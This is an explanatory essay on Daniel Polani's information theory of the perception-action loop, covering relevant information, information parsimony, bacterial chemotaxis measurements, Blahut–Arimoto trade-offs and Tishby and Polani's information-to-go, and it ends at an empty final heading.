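# Daniel Polani's information theory of the perception-action loop

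## What does it mean to describe an agent by the information that flows through it?

An animal senses its surroundings, acts on what it senses, and by acting changes what it will sense next. This cycle is the perception-action loop. Daniel Polani, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, has worked since the early 2000s on describing it with information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. This approach treats an agent, whether an organism, a robot or a simulated creature, as a set of channels that carry information from the world to its sensors, on to its actions and back into the world. Polani and his collaborators have used this description to define several measures. Relevant information is the least information an agent needs for a task, and information-to-go extends this measure over a whole future course of action. Empowerment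 is how much an agent could affect what it will later sense.

Polani came to the subject through the evolution of sensors. Evolution explores locally, by making small changes to existing bodies, and in a 2016 interview for the Convergent Science Network podcast he said he had been puzzled by how such a search could find sensory channels that carry information relevant to a species' survival. He conjectures that information itself guides the search. A crude sensor that delivers a little useful information is worth refining, the refined sensor delivers more than its first use required, and the surplus makes other uses possible. Van Dijk and Polani built a formal model of such drives in *Informational drives for sensor evolution*. One of the cases to explain was bats, which use hearing for what other animals do with vision. Stating the idea exactly requires a measure of how much information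 a sensor delivers.

### Shannon's measures

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

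I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

It is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero only when they are independent.

An insect might live in a world that is bright or dark with equal probability, with a light sensor that gives the wrong reading one time in ten. Its uncertainty is 1 bit before a reading and about 0.47 bits afterwards, the entropy of a 90/10 split, so each reading provides about 0.53 bits. In a place that is bright 90% of the time, the insect has less uncertainty to begin with, and the same sensor provides only about 0.21 bits.

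Channel capacity removes this dependence on the surroundings. It is the largest mutual information the channel can carry when its inputs have the most favourable distribution:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

The insect's sensor has a capacity of 0.53 bits, reached when bright and dark are equally likely. This capacity is the same wherever the insect lives. Polani's measures of how much information a behavior requires use the information that actually flows, while empowerment uses a capacity.

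Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, will matter for information-to-go. It is Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)], the average number of bits lost by predicting with q when the true distribution is p. Mutual information is the special case that compares the joint distribution of X and Y with the one they would have if they were independent.

None of these formulas contains anything about usefulness. A sensor that perfectly tracked the shape of the clouds would score very well.

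### The loop as a causal network

A cycle is hard to model with probabilities because every part depends on every other, so *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* (Tishby and Polani, 2011) unrolls the perception-action loop in time. In its version, each time step t has a world state Wₜ, a sensor reading Sₜ, a memory Mₜ and an action Aₜ. The world state determines the reading, perhaps with noise. The reading and the previous memory Mₜ₋₁ produce the new memory, which produces the action. The action and the present world state then produce Wₜ₊₁. Each variable has a conditional probability, such as p(sₜ|wₜ) for the sensor, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole history. One can then compute the mutual information between any two variables in that history, such as where an agent started and what its memory holds ten steps later.

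The approach has forerunners. In 1956 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby argued in his law of requisite variety that a regulator needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must cancel. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, treat that law as a basic form of the idea that information is a key resource for organisms. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd gave control a sharper treatment in 2000. They compared an open-loop controller, which acts blindly, with a closed-loop controller, which senses first, and looked at how much entropy each can remove from the system it controls:

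ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, at best) + I(X;C),

where X is the state of the system and C is the controller's information about it. Every bit of extra order has to come in through the sensors. Polani told his interviewer that he found this result "very cool", because it means that decisions of a given quality have a minimum informational price.

A similar limit applies at every stage inside the agent. By the data processing inequality, if X affects Z only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so later stages cannot restore information about X that an earlier stage lost. Suppose the insect's legs also garble the sensor's reading one time in ten. Its movements then match the light 82% of the time, and the information that reaches its behaviour drops from 0.53 bits to 0.32.

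The interviewer, the neuroscientist Paul Verschure, objected that animals seem to exceed this limit. A male moth's heart responds to traces of pheromone far too faint for any single receptor on its antennae to detect. Polani replied that an animal that integrates its readings over time has a much larger effective bandwidth, and that the inequality then applies to the whole stream of readings.

*Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2004) describes a simulated agent on an endless grid with a signal source at the centre. The agent's one sensor showed which of the four neighbouring cells had the strongest signal. The agent started somewhere in a block of 25 cells, so there were about 4.6 bits of uncertainty about its starting position, and it moved for five steps. An evolutionary search looked for small controllers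 whose final memory held as much information as possible about the starting cell. No controller could retain more of this information than its sensor readings contained, but controllers that could move freely clearly did better than those that had to follow the gradient. An agent in a perception-action loop can influence which readings it gets by moving.

The network of world, sensor, memory and action stays the same if you swap world with memory and sensor with action, so the diagram alone doesn't determine which half is the agent. Tishby and Polani point to a practical difference, which is that the connections inside an agent can adapt, while those of the environment are slow or hard to change. In the interview, Polani also suggested, as explicit speculation, that the world is the part with simple, compressible rules and the agent is the part whose wiring can be almost arbitrarily complicated.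 He called memory half environment and half agent. In practice the modeller chooses where to draw the boundary, and the number of bits that cross it depends on that choice.

Much of the later theory uses a smaller network. Tishby and Polani assume that the agent could in principle see the full state of the world, so W and S merge into a single variable S, and they drop memory. This leaves a state, an action that depends on it, and a next state that depends on both. The agent's behaviour is its policy p(a|s), the rule by which it picks actions, and I(S;A) measures how much its actions depend on the state. An agent that takes the same action in every state has I(S;A) = 0, even if it senses the state perfectly.

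### "Information: Currency of Life?"

All of this would hold even if organisms had no reason to limit how much information they process. The claim that they do have a reason is a biological one, associated with *Information: Currency of Life?* (Polani, 2009), a position paper in the HFSP Journal. Biology has few universal principles, and the paper's examples are the genetic code and the use of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Polani proposed that a large class of principles based on Shannon information might join them, and he discussed ways to formulate these principles.

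Tishby and Polani, citing the 2009 paper, argue that if acquiring and processing information uses up an organism's resources, selection should favour sensors that capture the information relevant to reward, "but no more". This step matters most for the later theory. Its general form is information parsimony, the hypothesis that organisms reach the performance they need with as little information processing as possible.

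Polani also argues that some sensors work close to the limits of physics. The rods of the human eye, for example, respond to single photons. He takes such cases as a hint that information is a major driver of evolution. This fits slightly awkwardly with parsimony, because a sensor at the physical limit looks like evidence that selection favors taking in more information. The two are compatible if need comes first, so that selection favors acuity where it is useful and parsimony elsewhere. Polani illustrates this with an emergency service. If escaping a predator takes ten bits per second, the animal must have those ten bits available, so it should not tie them up while grazing.

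Parsimony is harder to reconcile with Polani's account of how sensors evolve, in which surplus information lets a species drift from one goal to another. Selection for "no more" than the valuable part would remove that surplus. Perhaps selection removes it slowly enough for drift to happen first, but then the theory would fit both sensors that capture surplus information and sensors that don't, and it is difficult to see what evidence would count against it.

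It is also not obvious which bits to count, because an organism can use little information at one arrow of the network and a lot at another. Someone who checks a map at every corner relies more on sensing and less on memory than someone who has learned the route. Van Dijk's doctoral thesis, *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, found similar shifts in models of agents, where layered decisions and a small memory reduced some bandwidth requirements and raised others.

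Later work from Polani's group mostly assumes parsimony. Van Dijk calls it a premise, and *Embodiment and Its Influence on Informational Costs of Decision Density* (2021) introduces it as an assumption about what organisms attempt. In *Space Emerges from What We Know*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2020) assume only that organisms have limited capacity to process information, which is much weaker because an organism might still use all of that capacity. Marzen and DeDeo (2016) point out that earlier authors in neuroscience looked for codes that maximise the information between stimulus and response for a given energy budget. Marzen and DeDeo also minimise the information, weighing it against the harm an organism suffers when it confuses one input with another.

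### What flies and bacteria show

The best supported part of the argument concerns the energy needed to process information. Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson (1998), in *The metabolic cost of neural information*, estimated this energy from recordings in the blowfly's retina. Sending one bit across a chemical synapse takes about 10,000 ATP molecules, and a photoreceptor or an interneuron uses between one and ten million per bit. The thermodynamic minimum for handling a bit is less than the energy of a single ATP molecule, so the machinery of nerve cells accounts for nearly all of the energy used. Polani accepts that the link between this minimum and cognition becomes very tenuous at higher levels of an organism.

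The energy needed per bit also varies. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding*, compared four species of fly. A photoreceptor in the dark already uses energy at about 20% of its maximum rate, so the energy per bit falls as the cell transmits more, and a fly that halves its information rate saves less than half the energy. Across species, however, cells with higher top information rates use more energy for every bit. Those top rates run from about 200 bits per second in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* to about 1,000 in the flesh fly *Sarcophaga*. Selection should therefore favor losing capacity that an animal does not use. The argument for saving energy by transmitting less from moment to moment is weaker, and a theory that assumes every bit takes the same energy is an approximation in either case.

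Polani himself raised a further problem with the word "currency". In the abstract of his keynote for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), he ranked information close to energy in importance, but noted that "unlike energy, information is not additive". Two sensors that deliver one bit each deliver only one bit in total if they report the same thing. Two sensors can also provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone. If each independently reads 0 or 1 at random, and food is present exactly when the readings differ, either reading alone leaves the odds of food at even, but the two together show whether food is present. Unlike calories, the bits from an animal's sensors can't simply be summed, so the value of a new sensor depends on which others the animal already has.

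For the link between information and performance, the best evidence comes from the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. It swims straight for about a second, tumbles into a random new direction, and swims again, and it delays the next tumble when the concentration of an attractant is rising. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, derived a ceiling on how fast such a swimmer can climb a gradient:

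v/v₀ ≤ F √(ln 2 · İ / 12D).

Here v is the speed up the gradient, v₀ the swimming speed, İ the information in bits per second that passes from the chemical signal to the cell's behaviour, and D the rate at which random jostling turns the cell off course. F depends on how the cell tumbles and is about 0.53 for a typical cell. The team measured the information in single cells, at the enzymes that relay signals from the receptors, and tracked other cells as they swam up gradients. In shallow gradients a cell gets on the order of 0.01 bits per second. Even determining whether conditions are improving before each tumble would take about 1 bit per second. Yet the cells climbed at about 66% of the highest speed possible with the information they had.

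So information does limit what this organism can do, and the organism uses most of the information it has. Because speed grows with the square root of information, doubling the speed takes four times as much information. If each additional bit requires the same resources, there must be a point beyond which the gain in speed no longer justifies them.

*E. coli* is a much worse example of sensing near the physical limit. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria come close to the accuracy that the random arrival of molecules permits, and many biophysicists built on that claim. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues tested it in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), and Nature Physics published the result in January 2026. A cell learns about a gradient only through arriving molecules, so by the data processing inequality, no later stage can carry more information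 about the gradient than the arrivals do. In very shallow gradients the cells encoded at most about 1.4% of that limit, and in the steepest gradient analysed about 10%. Noise from the cell's own signalling is much larger than the noise from the arrivals. An earlier estimate had put a marine bacterium, *Vibrio ordalii*, within a factor of about six of the limit, but by the new calculation it is also far below it.

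Whether this supports or weakens the parsimony hypothesis depends on why the cells fall short of the limit. Mattingly and colleagues list several possible reasons. The sensor has to work over a wide range of concentrations, and the same cluster of receptors detects many different chemicals. The cell may also have other tasks, such as staying at a concentration peak. Or the cell might be able to get more information, but only by using more resources than the information is worth. Only this last explanation is parsimony in Polani's sense. They suggest that if some individual cells or mutants came much closer to the limit, this would rule out hard constraints on the machinery, leaving resource use or competing tasks as the explanation.

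In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, a commentary on the work, Endres (2026) notes that even the best cells remain well below the limit. He adds that in simulations an ideal cell that used every arriving molecule climbed only a few times faster, and suggests that real cells may not need more information than they get. This is what we would expect from parsimony, but a cell with poor receptors and no pressure to improve them would look much the same.

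These measurements follow information in one direction, from the signal to the cell. Das and ten Wolde (2026), in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, add the way back. They use transfer entropy, the information that the past of one signal adds about the next value of another, beyond what that other signal's own past already gives. T₁ runs from the concentration to the cell's internal reading of it, and T₂ from that reading, through movement, to the concentration the cell meets next. For a model cell that tries to stay near a peak in a shallow gradient, performance depends on these two numbers alone:

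P/P₀ = T₁ / ½(x + 1/x), where x = √((2T₂ + 1)² − 1).

P is the inverse of the variance in the cell's position, and P₀ is a reference value that removes the units. The corresponding relation matched simulations of *E. coli* climbing a gradient, without any fitted parameters. Das and ten Wolde call information a "universal currency" for navigation, which comes close to Polani's title. Performance rises in proportion to T₁, but as T₂ increases, performance peaks at x = 1, where T₂ is about 0.21 in the model's units, and then falls. A cell that steers too hard turns the noise in its own sensor into motion, so it navigates badly even though plenty of information flows in both directions.

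So a count of bits needs some account of which bits are useful. In *The Physics of Life*, a review in the journal PRX Life, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) base their account on semantic information, roughly the information a system needs about its surroundings to keep existing. Researchers usually measure it by scrambling the correlations between a model organism and its environment and seeing how much this reduces the organism's survival. A hurricane sustains itself far from equilibrium without acquiring or using information about its environment, so it differs from a bacterium on this measure. Bartlett and colleagues treat semantic information as a distinctive feature of living systems and suggest that it could help in the search for life beyond Earth, but they explicitly present it as a metric, not a definition of life.

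Semantic information emphasizes the benefit of information, measured by survival, whereas the parsimony hypothesis emphasizes the burden of handling the information an organism needs to perform as well as it must. A bacterium whose signalling carried a lot of irrelevant detail would bear a large burden for little benefit. Polani separates useful information from the rest by fixing a task, then looking for the least mutual information between states and actions with which an agent can still do it.

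## How much information does a task require?

Polani's way of picking out useful information grew out of a method for compressing signals. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, use recorded speech as an example. A transcript of the words has far less entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, so someone who only wants the words can throw away nearly all of the signal. Someone who wants to know who is speaking has to keep different parts of it. Shannon's own theory of lossy compression, rate-distortion theory, leaves this choice to the engineer, who must supply a function that scores how bad each possible error is. Tishby and colleagues replace that function with a second variable Y, such as the transcript. The relevant information in a signal X is then the information X provides about Y. To extract it, they look for a compressed version X̃ that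 minimises

I(X;X̃) − β I(X̃;Y).

I(X;X̃) is the number of bits that the compressed version X̃ keeps from the signal X, I(X̃;Y) is the number of bits X̃ provides about Y, and β sets how much weight the second quantity gets. When β is zero, the best compressed version keeps nothing, and it keeps more detail as β grows.

### The action as the measure of relevance

Animals have no transcript to define which information in a signal is relevant. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for the Quantification of Relevance*, Polani, Martinetz and Kim (2001) therefore took the state of the world S as the signal and used the agent's own action A as the second variable, Y. They reasoned that information about the world is relevant to an agent only if it can guide what the agent does.

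The actions also have to be good for the agent, so the theory assumes a utility U(s,a), a number for how good it is to take action a in state s. In the 2001 version, the agent chose with equal probability among the best actions in each state, which can overstate how much information it needs. Suppose there are two equally likely states. In state 1 only action 1 is optimal, while in state 2 actions 1 and 2 are equally good. An agent that splits evenly in state 2 takes action 1 three quarters of the time, so H(A) is 0.81 bits. Its actions have 0 bits of uncertainty in state 1 and 1 bit in state 2, or 0.5 on average, which leaves I(S;A) ≈ 0.31 bits. Yet the agent could take action 1 in both states without losing any utility, and that would require no information about the state.

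Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues (2006), in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, removed this problem by taking a minimum:

I(S;A*) = min I(S;A), over all policies that use only optimal actions.

In its strict form, relevant information is zero if one action is optimal in every state. If every state requires a different action, it equals the state entropy H(S), because the agent has to identify the state exactly.

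In the 1960s Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, defined the value of information as the gain in utility from having it. As *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains, analysts express this value as an expected gain in money or utility, or as the most one should pay for the information. Relevant information instead measures how many bits of information a task requires, which allows comparisons between tasks whose rewards have nothing in common.

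The value of information can change greatly while the amount a task requires stays the same. Suppose a quiz show candidate chooses between two doors, one hiding a prize of 100,000 and the other nothing, with the prize equally likely to be behind either. Choosing the right door with certainty requires 1 bit of information, and that knowledge is worth 50,000, since a guess wins half the time. If the worse door pays 99,999 instead, the same knowledge is worth only half a unit of money. The relevant information is still 1 bit, because under the strict definition the candidate must always choose the best door.

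### Giving up some reward

An organism with limited capacity would hardly spend a bit on that last unit. Polani and colleagues therefore relaxed the definition and looked for the policy that minimises

I(S;A) − β E[U(S,A)],

where E[U(S,A)] is the expected utility and β is the trade-off parameter. As β goes to infinity the policy uses only optimal actions, and among these it finds the cheapest in bits. At smaller values it gives up some utility to save information. If the candidate with one empty door is content to be right 90% of the time, 0.53 bits are enough, the same amount that the insect's light sensor provided. The last ten percentage points take almost as much information as the first forty above chance.

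The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard tool of rate-distortion theory, finds the best policy. It starts with a guess at p(a), the overall frequency of each action, and repeats two steps:

1. For each state, set π(a|s) = p(a) e^(βU(s,a)) / Z(s), where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Recompute the frequencies from the new policy: p(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s), summed over the states.

Each action's probability thus starts at its overall frequency and rises in states where its utility is high. In the example with the shared action, if β is very large and both actions start equally frequent, the agent always takes action 1 in state 1. In state 2 the utilities are equal, so the policy copies the overall frequencies and gives action 1 a probability of ½. The overall frequency of action 1 rises to ¾, which becomes its probability in state 2 in the next round, followed by ⅞ and so on towards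 1. The algorithm thus increasingly favors the action that works in both states, and the information falls from 0.31 bits to 0.14, then to 0.07, and towards zero.

For the doors, p(a) stays at one half by symmetry. If the prize counts as 1 and the empty door as 0, a β of about 2.2 makes the candidate choose correctly 90% of the time. (The formula uses powers of e, so β weighs utility against information measured in nats, of about 1.44 bits each.) With the same β and utility scale, if the worse door pays 99,999, the candidate is almost exactly as likely to choose it as the better one, and needs practically no information. For single decisions like these, with a fixed distribution of states, the algorithm provably reaches the minimum.

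### When one decision leads to another

In most tasks the utility of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. A move towards a cliff is harmless for an agent that reliably turns back and dangerous for one that often fails to. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can maximise reward over time, handles this with a value function V(s), the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards under its policy. The utility of an action is then the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states:

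U(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + V(s′)].

To compute V, value iteration starts from any guess, substitutes it into the right-hand side, averages over the policy's actions to get a better guess, and repeats.

If the agent has to act optimally, one can compute the optimal values first and then run Blahut–Arimoto, because those values don't depend on which optimal policy the agent uses. Once the agent gives up some reward, the values and the policy depend on each other. Polani and colleagues therefore alternated between value iteration and the policy update until both stopped changing. This converged to a single solution in every example they tried, but they had no proof, and in 2011 Polani still described convergence as a conjecture.

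Later work has proved convergence only in part. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, show that the inner loop converges for any fixed values, at a rate of 1/M after M rounds. Their only evidence that the whole procedure converges is successful runs in grid worlds. Ordinary value iteration can treat each state separately, but here p(a) depends on what the agent does in every state, so the standard proofs don't carry over.

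Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund (2017), in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, studied a related problem with a fixed number of steps, in which the policy also determines how often each state occurs. They proved that their algorithm approaches stationary points, where no small change to the policy gives a first-order improvement. Problems of this kind can have several such points, and the best solution may not be unique. In their smallest example, an agent is penalized whenever its action doesn't match the current state, and its action becomes the next state. Always choosing 0 or always choosing 1 makes the next state predictable and saves information. The algorithm can also stop at a worse solution between these two.

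Researchers have used the trade-off despite the missing proof. Leibfried and Grau-Moya based a learning algorithm for simulated robots on it, and *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the same I(S;A) from reward under the name "policy complexity".

### A colony that barely knows its size

Polani and colleagues applied the double loop to a model of early multicellular life. A colony of cells can reproduce once it has 100 cells. At each step it risks some cells on growth, and these double with probability 0.4 and otherwise all die. The remaining cells are safer, but their number falls by a fixed proportion. The state is the colony's size, the action is the number of cells to risk, and the value is the chance of ever reaching 100 cells. If all sizes below 100 are equally likely, the uncertainty about the state is about 6.6 bits.

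When the cells held back shrink by half at each step, the optimal strategy needs 4.84 bits and succeeds with probability 0.28, averaged over starting sizes. A strategy with 1.73 bits succeeds with probability 0.27, and a colony with almost no information about its own size succeeds with probability 0.20. The last three bits therefore improve the colony's chances by only about one percentage point, and if acquiring information takes even modest resources, a colony that economizes should do without them. A researcher who assumed that real organisms follow the optimal strategy would greatly overestimate how much they need to know.

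The requirement also doesn't rise steadily as the world gets harsher. The optimal strategy needs 3.70 bits when there is no decay and 5.36 bits when the decay is 10%, which is more than it needs at 50%. All of these figures assume that the colony acts as a single decision-maker. Real cells would have to coordinate to act on the colony's total size, and the model leaves out what that coordination would require.

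### Walls and consistent actions

The body and the surroundings can also reduce the information an agent needs. In *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden* (2011), Polani placed an agent on an 11 by 11 grid. The agent could move north, east, south or west, and received a reward of −1 for each step until it reached the goal. He put the goal in the north-east corner, then in the centre. In a third version, he returned the goal to the corner but randomly shuffled the names of the four actions in each cell. He shuffled them only once, before computing the agent's policy.

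| Goal | Information per step for the shortest routes | Average steps on the shortest routes | Average steps with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.166 bits | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Centre | 1.17 bits | 5.5 | about 205 |
| Corner, shuffled actions | over 1.1 bits | 10.1 | over 222 |

The corner figure is easy to reconstruct. North and east are both optimal in most of the grid, so the agent can toss a coin between them without knowing where it is. It has to pick a particular direction only in the 20 cells along the two walls that lead to the corner, and doing so takes 1 bit. The average over all 121 cells is 20/121, or about 0.17 bits. An agent with no information can toss the coin everywhere. When it runs into a wall, it stays where it is and tries again until it moves along the wall towards the corner, so it needs only about four extra steps on average.

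Nothing guides an agent towards the centre of the grid. The useful pair of moves differs between the four quarters, and an agent with no information can only wander at random. Shuffling the actions has a similar effect on the corner task. The shortest routes are no longer than before, and an observer would see the agent follow them in the same way, but the agent now has to find out in each cell what each action does.

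In ordinary reinforcement learning, shuffling the action labels doesn't change the task. The extra bit could therefore be a fact about bodies or just an artefact of how mutual information handles labels. Polani answers that an embodied agent keeps the same actions as it moves from place to place. If the labels stand for motor commands, shuffling them is a physical change. An animal whose leg muscles had a different effect at every spot would have a harder control problem, even if it walked the same paths.

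However, I(S;A) can't be used to determine which labels are right. One could relabel the actions so that action 1 always means "one step closer to the goal". The agent would then need no information, because the actuator would have to find the way. Compass directions also hide some of this work, though less, since something has to keep track of north. The dependence on labels therefore seems to be a real insight when the agent's anatomy independently determines which actions count as the same, but if the modeller decides this, the number of bits reflects the modeller's choice as much as it reflects the agent.

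### Layers, goals and spare information

The agent's internal organisation also changes how much information a task requires. In *Hierarchical Behaviours*, Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2009) used a grid task in which a simple agent needs 1.27 bits per step. They split its decisions into a higher level, which picks one of two general options, and a lower level, which picks the move. The levels needed 0.83 and 0.98 bits, for a total of 1.81, but the larger of these is almost a quarter less than the simple agent needed. An agent that remembered its previous action needed 1.2 bits on average over two steps, though the first step took 1.32. Which design is more parsimonious depends on whether the aim is to limit the total or the largest single channel.

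An agent with many possible tasks also has to keep track of its current goal. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What Do You Want to do Today?*, define relevant goal information as the minimum I(G;A|S) needed for a given level of performance, where G is the goal. It measures how much actions depend on the goal once the state is known. In a grid with six rooms, an agent could achieve close to 90% of the best performance with half the goal information that optimal behaviour required. It needed the most goal information near doorways and where routes between them cross, because it had to commit to a room there. Van Dijk and colleagues also use goal information to define sub-goals. An agent reaches a sub-goal when information about the goal that did not matter before starts to guide its actions. A bee, for example, first needs to know which patch of flowers to fly to, and needs to know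 which flower only when it arrives.

Mutual information is symmetric, so an agent whose actions depend little on its goal also reveals little about that goal to an observer. An agent can therefore hide its intentions as a by-product of using less information. Such behaviour alone would be weak evidence that an animal is being secretive.

Van Dijk's thesis, *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, returns to the evolution of sensors. Its model shows that even a sensor with no more capacity than its task requires can carry additional information, which van Dijk calls concomitant information. The sensor can't drop this without losing relevant information. In the earlier example of two sensors that reveal food only in combination, suppose one sensor detects dampness. The animal can also use it to find damp places, one of which might be good for laying eggs.

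This result partly resolves the conflict between parsimony and Polani's idea that surplus information lets species move into new niches. Selection for the smallest adequate sensor would not remove a surplus that the original task depends on. The result shows only that such a surplus is possible in principle. Biologists would have to measure how often real sensors have one and whether it tends to be useful for anything else.

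### What the number depends on

Relevant information depends on the assumed distribution of states. If the prize is behind the left door nine times out of ten, a candidate who always opens the left door is right 90% of the time with no information. Being right that often requires 0.53 bits when the doors are equally likely. Relevant information depends just as much on the utility function. In the colony model, utility is the chance of reproducing, which is a natural choice, but for most animals nobody knows the utility function in any detail.

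The minimum can also be lower than a simple device would achieve. Polani's corner agent needs as little as 0.166 bits only because it randomises. An agent that walks north until it hits the wall and then goes east has equally short routes and needs only a sense of touch, but its actions carry about 0.4 bits of information about its position. I(S;A) does not include the difficulty of randomising, although an organism may find a fixed habit easier to produce than well-balanced random choices.

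Relevant information doesn't measure all the effort a task takes. Polani and colleagues set aside the effort of acquiring information, and Polani set aside the effort of learning the policy. The measure also leaves out computation. For example, stating whether a number is prime conveys at most 1 bit, however long the number is and however much work it takes to find out. A task with low relevant information can therefore still be hard, even though an agent can do it with actions that depend only weakly on the state.

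The grid study also holds the distribution of states fixed, whatever the agent does. An agent that tosses a coin between north and east on its way to the corner needs information only along the two walls. These make up about a sixth of the grid, but the agent takes more than a third of its steps there, so it actually needs more than 0.166 bits per step. An agent might avoid such places by taking a somewhat longer route on which it needs less information. *A space of goals* (2021) describes such routes, which are longer but simpler and safer, and calls them infodesics. To choose between routes this way, an agent has to weigh the information it will need later as well as the information it needs now.

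## What does it cost to act well over a whole future?

An agent that plans its route by what it will need to know later must add up information over every future step. Tishby and Polani's 2011 theory does this, starting from an analogy between routes and codes. In a maze where every junction is a roundabout, a driver either leaves or stays on at each exit, so a route can be written as a string of zeros and ones. If nothing is random, the starting point and the string together determine where the driver ends up, and joining a string from A to B with one from B to C gives a string from A to C. Tishby and Polani call the length of the shortest string between two places the decision complexity.

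Real environments are partly random, and some tasks, such as staying alive, have no final destination. The theory therefore replaces the count of binary decisions with an expected number of bits. An efficient code uses about log₂(1/q) bits for an event of probability q, so common events get short codes and rare events get long ones. Shannon's theorems about such codes hold for long sequences, but a trip through a maze may last only ten steps. To apply them to short trips, Tishby and Polani suggest imagining that the agent repeats its trip forever, or that many decision processes share one pool of capacity, though they left the proof for later.

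### Information-to-go

Suppose the agent is in state s and has just chosen action a. Information-to-go, written J here, compares the future that its policy will actually produce with a much simpler expectation:

J(sₜ,aₜ) = E log₂ [ p(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂, … | sₜ, aₜ) / ( p̂(sₜ₊₁) π̂(aₜ₊₁) p̂(sₜ₊₂) π̂(aₜ₊₂) … ) ].

The numerator is the true probability of a future sequence of states and actions. The denominator is a prior that treats all the steps as independent. In the 2011 version, p̂ gives every state the same probability, and π̂(a) is how often the policy takes action a on average over those states. J is large when the future is much more specific than it would be under this prior.

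An infinite sum of this kind would be hopeless to compute directly, but the loop has a helpful structure. The next state depends only on the present state and action, and the next action depends only on the next state. The probability of the whole future is therefore p(s′|s,a) times π(a′|s′) times the probability of everything after that. The prior is a product too, and the logarithm of a ratio of products is a sum of logarithms, so the first step separates from the rest:

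J(s,a) = E[ log₂ p(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′) + log₂ π(a′|s′)/π̂(a′) + J(s′,a′) ].

The first term, the environment's response, measures how strongly the action determines the next state. The second, the agent's decision, measures how far the agent's choice in that state departs from its average behaviour.

In a world of four states, the prior gives each a probability of ¼. If an action is certain to lead to one particular state, the environment's term is log₂(1/¼) = 2 bits. If the agent is certain to choose a particular action in that new state, and chooses it half the time overall, the decision term is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit, and the total for the step is 3 bits. On ice, where the first action might lead to either of two states with equal probability, the environment's term would be only 1 bit. If all four states were equally likely, it would be zero.

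### Adding reward

Tishby and Polani then subtract the value-to-go, weighted by β:

F(s,a) = J(s,a) − β Q(s,a),

where Q(s,a) is the reward the agent can expect from now on if it starts with action a. They call F the free energy, after a similar quantity in physics. Both parts obey one-step recursions, so F does as well. With logarithms now to base e, the policy that minimises it satisfies

π(a|s) = π̂(a) e^(−F(s,a)) / Z(s),

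with Z(s) in the same role as before. This is a soft policy, meaning that worse actions keep some probability. If two actions are equally common overall and promise the same reward, but one leads to a future that requires 1 bit more, the agent takes that one half as often as the other.

To find the policy, the algorithm goes round a loop:

1. Update F for every state and action with the one-step recursion, as in Bellman's equation for value.
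2. Compute the soft policy from F.
3. Recompute the average action frequencies π̂(a) from the new policy, as in Blahut–Arimoto.

The earlier double loop for relevant information also alternated between values and policies, but the only thing it counted from later steps was their reward. F also includes the information needed for those steps, so that information affects the current choice.

The example is a small maze in which the agent starts in the lower left corner, the goal is in the upper right, and every step has a reward of −1. At small β the agent moves almost at random and takes a long time to reach the goal. As β grows, the policy becomes less random and the routes get shorter. In the limit of large β the agent takes a shortest route, and if several policies give equally short routes, the algorithm picks the one with the least information-to-go. An ordinary reinforcement learning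 algorithm would treat these policies as equally good.

### Environments that fit the reward

The same free energy can be minimised over the environment instead of the agent. No agent can do this at will, but Tishby and Polani speculate that evolution might slowly bring an organism's rewards and its surroundings into line. In what they call a perfectly adapted environment, the transition probabilities are exponential in the reward:

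p(s′|s,a) = p̂(s′) e^(β r(s,a,s′)) / Z(s,a).

Suppose an action can lead to two places, equally likely under the prior, with a reward of 1 in one and nothing in the other. At β = 2.2, it leads to the better place 90% of the time. Taking logarithms shows that the environment's information term equals β times the reward, minus a constant for each state and action. In this case, all information about the future is valuable, so an agent that seeks information about what comes next also seeks reward. Usually this isn't so, because much of what an animal could predict makes no difference to it.

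John Kelly found the best-known case of this kind, in gambling, in 1956. Suppose a gambler bets repeatedly on a fair coin at even odds, with a tip that is right 90% of the time. The best long-run strategy is to put 90% of the money on the tipped side and 10% on the other. The gambler's wealth then doubles on average 0.53 times per bet, which is exactly the number of bits of information in the tip.

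Tishby and Polani say that their hypotheses about adaptation are ultimately testable. Testing this one requires a measure of reward that does not come from the theory, such as the number of surviving offspring. For any environment, one can choose rewards that satisfy the formula by making likely transitions rewarding, so a biologist who inferred an animal's rewards from its surroundings would always find a perfect fit.

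### Whose information is it?

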